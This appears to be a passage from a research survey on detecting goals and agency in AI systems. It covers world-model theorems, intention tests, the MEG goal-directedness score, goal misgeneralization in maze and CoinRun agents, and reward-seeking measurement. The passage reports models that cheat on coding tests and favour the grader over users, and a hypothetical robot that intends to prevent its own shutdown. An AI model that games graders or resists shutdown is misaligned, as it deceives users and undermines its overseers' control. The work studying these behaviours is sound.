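The model has to be causal because correlations break when somebody intervenes. Cheese and its smell normally go together. If an experimenter sprays cheese scent on the left and the mouse knows this, it should ignore the scent. To do so, it needs to know that cheese causes the smell and not the reverse.

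The theorem requires a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. It also applies only where the system's action does not alter the part of the world that its utility depends on. For example, it covers betting on where the cheese is but not walking across ice. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does cover actions that change the world. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Suppose a system on the ice can take on any goal an observer gives it, and can always get back to the middle square. The observer asks it to try to move right 100 times, and to signal by its first move whether it is aiming to land on the right at most k times or more than k times. A capable system picks the more likely result. It will choose "more than k" for low values of k and switch to "at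 most k" when k reaches 75, so the observer learns that its attempts to move right succeed about 75 percent of the time.

The error in an estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the system can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.75 and n = 101, a system that never falls short gives an estimate within about 0.06. One that succeeds only half as often as it could still gives an estimate within 0.09. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from systems that failed some goals completely.

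They also prove that a system concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Its choices show which action is better but don't constrain the probabilities. Combining their result with the 2024 theorem, they conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. A system that knows what follows each action in a familiar environment can meet any goal there, even if it can't tell which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

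The 2025 proof assumes that the system never acts at random and sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the system achieves more than half of the best possible success rate on every goal. Acting at random makes the recovered model less accurate, but the error still shrinks toward zero as the goals get longer.

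These theorems prove that a system's policy contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the system consults a model when it acts. A table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem as well as a planner would. An observer also can't use the theorems to detect a goal, because judging how well the system performs requires already knowing the goal. Richens and colleagues describe their method as complementing inverse reinforcement learning, since it takes the goal as given and infers a model of the world.

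### Intention

Changing what an action leads to can also reveal which of its results a system was aiming for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

Suppose the mouse goes right, eats the cheese and steps on a bell. It would still go right if the bell were going to ring anyway, so it did not intend to ring the bell. But it would have no reason to prefer the right if it were going to get the cheese either way, so it did intend to get the cheese. If there is also water on the right, the mouse might still go right even if the cheese were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason for the action, and count everything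 in that set as intended.

The definition of intention includes means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off first, because it would skip any of these steps that was sure to happen anyway. Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs, so the definition excludes things the agent does not believe it can affect. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

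An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral version, where the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every change and changes its behavior only to do better.

They apply it to programs that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once it had the coin. Although both programs were frozen, the second one adapted because its input showed where the coin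 was.

### Language models

A language model can adapt to a change without retraining, even though its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If a user tells it that the heater is now a cooler, a capable model will give different instructions. Richens and Everitt study this kind of adaptation, in which the system learns of a change and has to act on what it already knows. By that standard, a language model can pass the test that the thermostat fails, even if we don't count its training process as part of the system.

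Ward and colleagues tried this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it steered a conversation about breakfast toward yellow fruit. It did not steer when the user mentioned a banana at the outset, but it still did when the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple was a control, showing that an arbitrary change to the prompt was not enough to change the behavior.

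In another test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In both explanations, the added sentence was meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed something else. This is a general difficulty with testing language models by describing a changed situation, because the description can also hint at how to behave. An experimenter can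 move a piece of cheese without giving the mouse any such hints.

In maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collected a key that opened no door. A model that collected keys only to open doors should have ignored that key, so the experiments come close to a test for terminal edges. To complete the test, an experimenter would move the key and check whether the model follows it. Even if it does, the terminal edge would be as consistent with a learned habit of collecting keys as with a desire for them.

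It is also somewhat unclear what "adapting its policy" means for a language model. One observer may say that the model has a single fixed policy that maps text to replies, and that a description of a change is just more input text. Another may say that each description gives the model a new policy. The two observers agree on every reply the model would produce, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition, only the second would conclude that the model adapts its policy.

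### Whether the labels decide the verdict

MacDermott and colleagues make a general version of this objection. They argue that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that an observer can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. They give the example of a mouse that observes the cheese before it moves. The algorithm finds an agent if the diagram has mechanism variables, but not if it has only ordinary variables.

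Kenton and colleagues suggest a practical reading in which mechanisms are whatever stays the same from trial to trial, but somebody still has to decide what a trial is. For example, a mouse might always follow the smell of cheese. If the cheese changes sides at every move, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable, and the mouse has one unchanging rule. If the cheese stays on one side for a month and the observer leaves smell out of the model, the cheese's position is a mechanism, and the mouse seems to switch from "always go left" to "always go right" when the cheese moves at the end of the month.

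The same relabeling could make a thermostat look like an agent, since it is always on in winter and always off in summer. The second check corrects this mistake. If somebody disconnects the heater, the thermostat still switches on in winter, so it isn't switching on in order to warm the room. The check would also identify a mouse that follows smells by pure reflex. Careful experiments can therefore correct many of the mistakes that labels cause, but only if the observer considers that the heater's wiring could change.

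MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict, and they note that their method, MEG, is easier to carry out than the causal method. However, they concede that its main weakness is that it scores behavior only under the conditions the observer happened to test, whereas the causal method checks whether behavior adapts when conditions change. On the ice, a mouse that goes right out of habit gets the full 0.69 nats for seeking cheese, because going right is the only optimal policy there. The causal method would detect the habit by moving the cheese and checking whether the mouse still goes right.

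They suggest calculating MEG under changed conditions as well, and leave the details to future work. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the rest, and a light shows the mouse which kind of trial it is in. The mouse with the habit now chooses the better side only half the time, so its score falls to 0, while a mouse that adapts keeps its score of 0.69 nats. This method combines a graded score with a test of adaptation, but the observer has to choose how much weight to give each condition. A thermostat, for example, scores 0.69 if it is always connected to a heater, 0.37 if a cooler replaces the heater in one trial out of ten, and 0 if that happens in half of them.

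## Which actions and which system to model

To model a mouse, an observer lists the actions it can choose from and decides what counts as part of the mouse. Either choice can change whether the mouse counts as pursuing a goal, even if its behavior stays the same.

### An option the mouse never takes

Every evening, a mouse goes from its nest to the kitchen through one of two tunnels, A or B. If an observer lists A and B as the only options, the mouse's MEG score for the goal of reaching the kitchen is zero. Both tunnels lead there, so the goal predicts the mouse's choice no better than a coin flip.

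Another observer adds a third option, staying home, which the mouse has never taken. A mouse that wants to arrive will take A or B, with no reason to prefer either, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/2. A uniform guess gives each of the three options 1/3. The score is therefore ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41 nats out of a possible 1.10. The score is the same whether the mouse alternates between the tunnels or always takes A.

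If a system always achieves a goal, and k of its n listed options would achieve it, the score is ln(n/k), where the observer controls both n and k.

| Options listed | Score for arriving | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel A, tunnel B | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tunnel A, tunnel B, stay home | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Left side of tunnel A, right side of tunnel A, tunnel B, stay home | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Tunnel A, tunnel B, ten different spots at home | 1.79 | 2.48 |

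The mouse behaves identically in every row, but the score changes because MEG compares the goal with random choice, and the list of options determines what counts as random. Listing only physically available options doesn't remove this dependence on the list, since the mouse could sit in any of ten spots.

Inverse reinforcement learning is at least as sensitive to the list of available actions. If the list contains only A and B, any reward for arriving fits the mouse's behavior, even a negative one. If the observer adds staying home and assumes Boltzmann choice with a positive β, the best-fitting reward for arriving is infinite for a mouse that has never stayed home.

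The number of options modeled affects compression less if the mouse always takes tunnel A, because "take tunnel A" is a shorter description than any that mentions a goal. Suppose the mouse takes A ten times out of ten and arriving is the only goal considered. Under the method of Orseau and colleagues, the probability that the mouse is an agent is about 1 percent with two options and 0.6 percent with three.

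With the causal method, an experimenter can find the goal without listing a third option. They close tunnel A on some days and let the mouse know. If the mouse wants to reach the kitchen, it will switch to tunnel B, and on those days it can score the full 0.69 nats for arriving. If it takes A out of habit, it will run into the barrier. The experimenter can also move the kitchen's food to the nest, and if the mouse then stays home, staying was a real option all along.

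### One decision or ten

Suppose the way to the cheese has ten forks, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of turns leads there. If the observer models each turn as a decision, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats. If the observer models the whole trip as one decision, to get the cheese or not, the same mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

An observer who models the trip as a single choice among 1,024 paths also gets 6.93, so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference in scores. The two-option summary gives a lower score because under it, a mouse choosing at random would succeed half the time, when a mouse turning at random would actually succeed once in 1,024 trips.

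The choice of which actions to model can change whether a less reliable mouse counts as pursuing the cheese. Suppose the mouse takes the correct turn with probability 0.9 at each of the ten forks and can't go back. It reaches the cheese on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of its trips. In the two-option summary, this is worse than a coin flip, so the signed version of MEG gives the mouse −0.05 for getting the cheese, as if it were weakly trying to avoid it. In the turn-by-turn model, the mouse succeeds about 357 times as often as it would by turning randomly, and it scores +1.77.

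### Tokens, messages and runs

An observer of a language model has unusually many options for what to count as an action, such as a token, a message, a tool call (an instruction that the model sends to another program) or a whole run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token raises the highest possible score by 11.5 nats, so the maximum for a 200-token message is about 2,300 nats. The maximum is 1.6 nats for a choice among five tools, and 0.69 nats for a run that the observer records only as a success or a failure.

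Modeling a system's actions in more detail can make its goal-directedness score misleading. Suppose a language model steers a toy mouse by replying with a single token, "left" or "right", and gives each reply half the time, wherever the cheese is. If the modeled options are just those two tokens, the model scores zero for getting the mouse to the cheese. If the options are all 100,000 tokens, it scores 5.1 nats, because a random token would almost never move the mouse. It would score the same for steering the mouse away from the cheese, because the score reflects the model's ability to give a valid reply, which both goals require.

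MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on whether the observer models decisions as binary or in finer detail. They suggest thinking of MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. This works well for the ten forks, where the summary only discards evidence, but less well for the steering model, where the finer description adds 5.1 nats of apparent evidence for a goal that has no influence on whether the model outputs "left" or "right".

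One remedy is to compare the model with random choice among valid replies. An evaluator can also restart the model many times from the same point to decide whether to score its messages or its tool calls. If the wording varies but the model always makes the same tool call, a goal might explain the call but is unlikely to explain the wording. The evaluator can then disable that tool and see whether the model reaches the same result another way.

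### What the system was able to do

A list of options can include actions the system can't take. To score language models against their own abilities, Everitt and colleagues had to find out what each model could have done.

In the simplest task set by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model for the height of one block and recorded how far off it was. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors from this record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The resulting towers showed what the model could have achieved by measuring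 as carefully as it did in the separate test. The researchers ran eight models 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

The score depends heavily on the estimate of the model's ability. With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16.5 cm. Compared with a perfect builder, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. If its measuring ability would allow an average of only 17 cm, it scores 0.75, and if its ability would allow only 16.5 cm, it scores 1.

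Some results suggest that the models could have done better. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and built a worse tower than it could have. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

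Everitt and colleagues also tested whether the models did worse on the larger tasks only because the conversations were longer. They had the Gemini models do the subtasks one by one in a single conversation at least as long as the one for the full task, and the models generally did better than on the full task. Conversation length therefore doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

The method still assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the separate tests. If it underperforms there too, the method will underestimate its abilities and make it look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues note that a score above 1 would indicate a misjudgment of the model's abilities, but a smaller misjudgment can go unnoticed. The result also depends on how they divide a task into subtasks, since a model can seem fully goal-directed under one division but not another.

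Arghal and colleagues combine ability tests with probes, which are meant to extract information about the goal from a model's internal activations. This evidence could help distinguish a model that failed to identify a better option from one that identified it and did something else.

### Forced choices

When researchers ask a language model what it prefers, its options are the answers the researchers allow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which outcome in each pair they would prefer, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

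They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent. They then fitted a utility to each outcome using a formula for the probability that a model prefers x to y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the model picks x 80 percent of the time, the average utilities differ by 1.19.

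The larger models' preferences were highly consistent. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing a favorite from each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

However, consistent choices can also come from always breaking ties the same way. Suppose a model is indifferent among all 500 outcomes but always picks the one whose description comes first alphabetically. Its choices will never form a cycle, and presenting each pair in both orders will not reveal the habit. The fitted utilities will predict its answers very well, even though it has no preference among the outcomes.

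Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. One of their examples is a choice between saving 10 lives in the United States and 10 in Nigeria. Without a neutral option, a model can express indifference only by splitting its answers evenly, and any habit that makes the split uneven will look like a preference for one country's people.

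Khan and colleagues also tested how much a question's format affects a model's answers. They gave five models, all now out of date, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

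A neutral answer is not conclusive either, because a model trained to avoid ranking lives by country may still favor one country when it allocates money or medicine. A better test is to ask twice, adding one life to a different country each time. A model that values the lives equally should choose 11 lives in Nigeria over 10 in the United States, and 11 in the United States over 10 in Nigeria. A model with a strong preference for either country will choose that country both times. A model that picks whichever country comes first alphabetically would produce the same pattern, so the researchers should also reword the descriptions.

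### Where the system ends

Moving the boundary of a system can change which options it seems to have. Suppose the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and a mouse with a blocked nose always goes right. If the observer counts the nose as part of the environment, the mouse receives no smell, so going right is the best it can do, and it scores 0.69 nats for pursuing the cheese. If the observer counts the nose as part of the mouse, the smell is available to the mouse, which could have followed it to the cheese every time. Going right succeeds only 90 percent of the time, so the score falls to 0.37 nats.

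*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies the same ambiguity in reinforcement learning. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. An engineer can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the learning algorithm may work the same way in both cases. But the best possible policy, its value, and the value of each action in each state can all differ, because an agent that sees the full image has more information to act on. The average reward of a fixed policy does not change. Similarly, the mouse gets the cheese 90 percent of the time whether the observer treats its nose as part of the mouse or part of the environment.

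This matters for inferring rewards because an observer has to know which options would have been better. Jiang proves that demonstrations by an optimal expert can be useless to a learner who sees less than the expert does. For example, a mouse chooses between two corridors that each end in a fork, with cheese on one side. In the first corridor, the cheese is on the left 90 percent of the time, and in the second it is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that can smell the cheese at the fork will find it in either corridor, so it has no reason to prefer one. An observer who leaves smell out of the model expects a mouse that wants cheese to choose the first corridor. When the mouse chooses at random, this observer concludes that it doesn't care about cheese.

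Comparing agents with devices has a similar problem. In their balloon experiments, Orseau and colleagues let devices respond only to their last move and the cell in front of them, while agents planned with the whole map. The agent hypothesis may therefore have done better partly because it had more information. Checking this would require giving both hypotheses the same inputs.

Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the boundary between actions and observations can also move over time, as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. A mouse may at first only observe a door opening, but once it learns to work the latch, opening the door becomes one of its actions.

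Leaving part of a process out of the model can change which thing counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which somebody then builds. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, their algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision instead. They consider this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer.

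Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example shows that a poorly drawn boundary can hide a goal completely. Many reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which chooses an action based on those predictions. For the mouse on ice, the critic would predict 0.7 for aiming right and 0.3 for aiming left, so the actor would aim right. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's goal as getting the highest predicted reward and the critic's goal as making accurate predictions. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction for the chosen action. If the critic predicted 0.7 and the mouse gets the cheese, R is 1 and the critic's utility is −0.09.

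Suppose an analyst draws a causal diagram in which only the critic is an agent. To find out what the system has an incentive to influence, the analyst checks which variables lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. Neither the mouse's position nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's predictions to their accuracy, so the analyst would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues call this diagram incorrect, because the whole system is clearly trying to influence both.

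A coarser diagram, which treats the actor and critic as a single agent, gives the right answer. In it, the agent's action affects the mouse's position, which affects the reward. The position and the reward both lie on the path to the agent's utility, so the analyst finds an incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, applied to the detailed system, correctly identifies two agents, but the test for incentives works only for a single agent. They leave a version for several agents to future work.

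An experimenter can test which parts belong together by holding one fixed. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. If the experimenter freezes the critic's predictions, the actor keeps aiming right, but if the critic can learn, its predictions change to 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left, and the actor starts aiming left. Only the actor and critic together adapt to get the cheese, so an observer has to include both to determine whether the system pursues the cheese. The same test applies to a frozen policy and the process that trained it, or to a group of AI agents that give one another instructions.

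## Which outcomes to measure

Two observers can agree on where a mouse ends and its environment begins, and on which moves it can make, but still disagree about its goal because they record different outcomes. In the small grid, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Mouse 1 always goes to the cheese, and mouse 2 always goes left. The table gives each mouse's score in nats under MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts the mouse's moves than random choice does. In each row, the observer considers every utility function over the recorded outcome and keeps the one that fits best.

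| What the observer records | Mouse 1 (goes to the cheese) | Mouse 2 (goes left) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which side it ends on | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, mouse 1 moves exactly as a mouse that reliably pursued the cheese would, so it gets the maximum score of ln 2, or 0.69. Mouse 2 goes toward the cheese in half the trials, so assuming that it wants or avoids cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin flip, and it scores zero.

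In the second row, a utility function can favor only the left, the right or neither, so it predicts the same probability of going left wherever the cheese is. A probability of 1 fits mouse 2 perfectly. Mouse 1 goes left half the time, so it scores zero for the same reason that mouse 2 did in the first row.

A utility function over both outcomes can depend on just one of them, so in the third row each mouse keeps the higher of its scores from the first two rows. But this row no longer distinguishes the mice, because the two outcomes together show where the cheese was. For example, if a mouse ends on the left without cheese, the cheese must have been on the right. A utility function can therefore reward any move in any situation, and all four deterministic policies score 0.69, including always running away.

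### Recording the system's own actions

The third row is a small example of an extreme case that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible with respect to its own actions. The class must include functions in which an action's value depends on the situation. Mouse 1, for example, scores zero when the only outcome measured is the side it ends on, which in this grid is the same as its move.

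MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a utility function that rewards only that reply predicts it perfectly. The model then gets the highest possible score, whether the reply is a proof or one word repeated 200 times. To learn about the model's goals, an observer has to measure an effect of the text, such as whether the user's program now runs.

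Ignoring the situation causes the opposite problem for a system that follows instructions. A mouse might be trained to fetch cheese when a light is red and water when it is blue. If each color appears half the time and only the fetched item is measured, an obedient mouse scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend also recording the instruction for such systems. The obedient mouse then scores 0.69, but so do a mouse that always fetches the wrong item and one that always fetches cheese.

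An observer who cares about obedience can instead record only whether the item matches the instruction, and use the signed version of MEG. For the goal of matching the instruction, the obedient mouse scores +0.69, the contrary mouse scores −0.69, and the mouse that only fetches cheese scores 0.

### Leaving out what the system wants

A goal can also concern something the observer did not record. Suppose a warm pipe runs along one side of the grid, and an experimenter moves it at random, independently of the cheese. A third mouse always goes to the pipe. It scores zero for the cheese, the side, and both together, because its moves look like coin flips to anyone who ignores the pipe. An observer who records warmth gives it 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limitation and say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

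The omission can also produce evidence for the wrong goal. If the pipe is on the same side as the cheese in four trials out of five, the third mouse gets the cheese 80 percent of the time. It scores 0.19 for getting the cheese, the same as a clumsy mouse that wants cheese and doesn't care about warmth.

The causal method can make a similar error. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits what an agent values but includes its direct causes, their algorithm labels those causes as what the agent values. For the mouse on ice, a model without the cheese would make the landing square look like the goal, because the mouse adjusts its aim when the ice changes and nothing in the smaller model explains why it would care where it lands.

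### Coarse and fine outcomes

The observer also has to choose how finely to record an outcome. A mouse in a square room always runs to the northeast corner, though it could run to any of the four. The mouse scores zero if the observer records only whether it is in the room. It scores ln(4/2), or 0.69, if the observer records whether it is in the northern or southern half, and ln 4, or 1.39, if the observer records which corner it is in.

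A finer variable can never lower the best-fitting score, because a utility function over corners can always assign two corners the same value. It can also reveal a real difference between mice. A mouse that picks at random between the two northern corners scores 0.69 at both levels of detail, while the first mouse's score doubles. However, the higher score doesn't show that the first mouse cares about the corner. The mouse may only want to be in the north and keep to the east out of habit.

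MacDermott and colleagues found a similar pattern in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upward with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy for each version.

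| Squares in the goal | Score for the stated reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that the program is pursuing it. The score for the stated reward therefore fell by half, with a slight rise at the end. But the program kept heading for the nearest goal squares. A reward for only those squares is harder to earn and predicts the program's path more closely, so the score for the best-fitting reward stayed high. Every policy in the table was optimal for the stated reward, so the falling score does not reflect any loss of skill.

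The right-hand column gives lower bounds, because the researchers used a neural network to search for the best reward, and such a search can stop before finding it. This evidently happened in the first row. The stated reward is one of the candidates, so a complete search would have scored at least 37.8.

In another experiment, the program took random moves part of the time:

| Share of random moves | Score for the stated reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
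|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall toward zero as behavior becomes more random, as they should. More surprisingly, making 10 percent of moves random cuts the score for the stated reward from 37.8 to 2.4. This is probably because MEG models a goal-directed system as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this program made both equally often.

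For example, suppose a mouse takes the wrong turn one time in ten at each of two forks, and a wrong turn lowers its reward by 1 at one fork and by 10 at the other. The mouse scores about 0.23 nats per decision for that reward, but 0.37 for one that penalizes both mistakes equally. Choosing the best-fitting reward in CliffWorld could likewise adjust the penalties to suit the program's mistakes. An observer who wants to know whether the program pursues the stated reward should be wary of this adjustment, because the better fit may describe how the researchers added noise.

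### A recommender that may be changing opinions

Observers who agree on which outcomes to include can still reach different verdicts when a diagram of those outcomes leaves out how one was produced. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content. If it is rewarded for each click, it may push users toward extreme opinions, because that makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, recommendations affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect predicted clicks, so they concluded that the system has no incentive to change opinions.

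Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the developers built the user model. Developers commonly train such models on past clicks, which already reflect how people's opinions changed.

Suppose a moderate user shown ten mild posts clicks on three, while one shown ten extreme posts ignores the first few, becomes more extreme and clicks on five. A model trained on these records predicts five clicks for extreme posts, so the system recommends them. If people's opinions never changed, the records would show perhaps two clicks on the extreme posts, and the system would recommend mild ones. The system's behavior therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people, which is Kenton and colleagues' test for whether it influences them in a goal-directed way.

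Now suppose the developers build the user model by showing people one post at a time and asking whether they would click on it. This model predicts two clicks for ten extreme posts, however much a long run of them would change someone's opinions. The system recommends mild posts and would do the same if opinions changed more easily or not at all, so by the same test it isn't trying to influence anyone.

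The original diagram fits both systems. To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each outcome and check whether a change in how people react to content also changes how the system predicts clicks. They conclude that analysts can rely on the simpler kind of diagram only if no mechanism except an agent's policy depends on another mechanism.

MEG would not distinguish the two systems if the observer recorded only the users' final opinions. One system always makes users more extreme and the other always leaves them moderate, so each gets the maximum score for some utility function over opinions. The causal test is more useful here because its result depends on why the system chose its recommendations.

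### Outcomes that coincide in training

If the cheese is always on the left, mouse 1 and mouse 2 make identical moves. Each scores 0.69 for getting the cheese and 0.69 for ending on the left, so their moves can't show which outcome each mouse is pursuing. Training often leaves the same ambiguity about which outcome an AI system is pursuing.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, they require that a goal explain the new behavior better than a mechanical rule does, using Orseau and colleagues'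 comparison of agents with devices.

A proxy goal can be a color or an object as well as a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it followed color more than shape. In a third maze, a program earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

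The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which programs trained with the coin at the far right learned to run to the end of the level. Recording only whether such a program gets the coin can be misleading, because a player who runs through a level often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a trained program got randomly placed coins in 59.1 percent of levels, but a baseline program got them in 55.5 percent. The trained program did not seek out the coin and would run right past it.

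A little variety in training can change which goal a program learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made programs much more likely to pursue the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting program still found coins placed anywhere. The mouse, however, kept favoring the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

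### Separating the grader's approval from the task

A similar ambiguity arises with language models trained by reinforcement learning. A grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, usually gives high scores when the model does what its developers intended. In those cases, a model that pursues high scores will act just like one that pursues the intended task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to distinguish these two goals. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

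*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a case where the conflict is easy to see. A model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Testing models through prompts is unreliable, though, because a model may disbelieve the prompt or recognize the test. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a conflict between grader and user to be a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

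Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs through further training. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. No document shows a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy can simply imitate an example. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

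grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Telling the model only what the grader prefers would not be enough, because a model whose goal is to please users might infer that users prefer the same thing. In preliminary tests by Højmark and colleagues, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After reading that European law favored comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and started using comprehensions.

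To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5.

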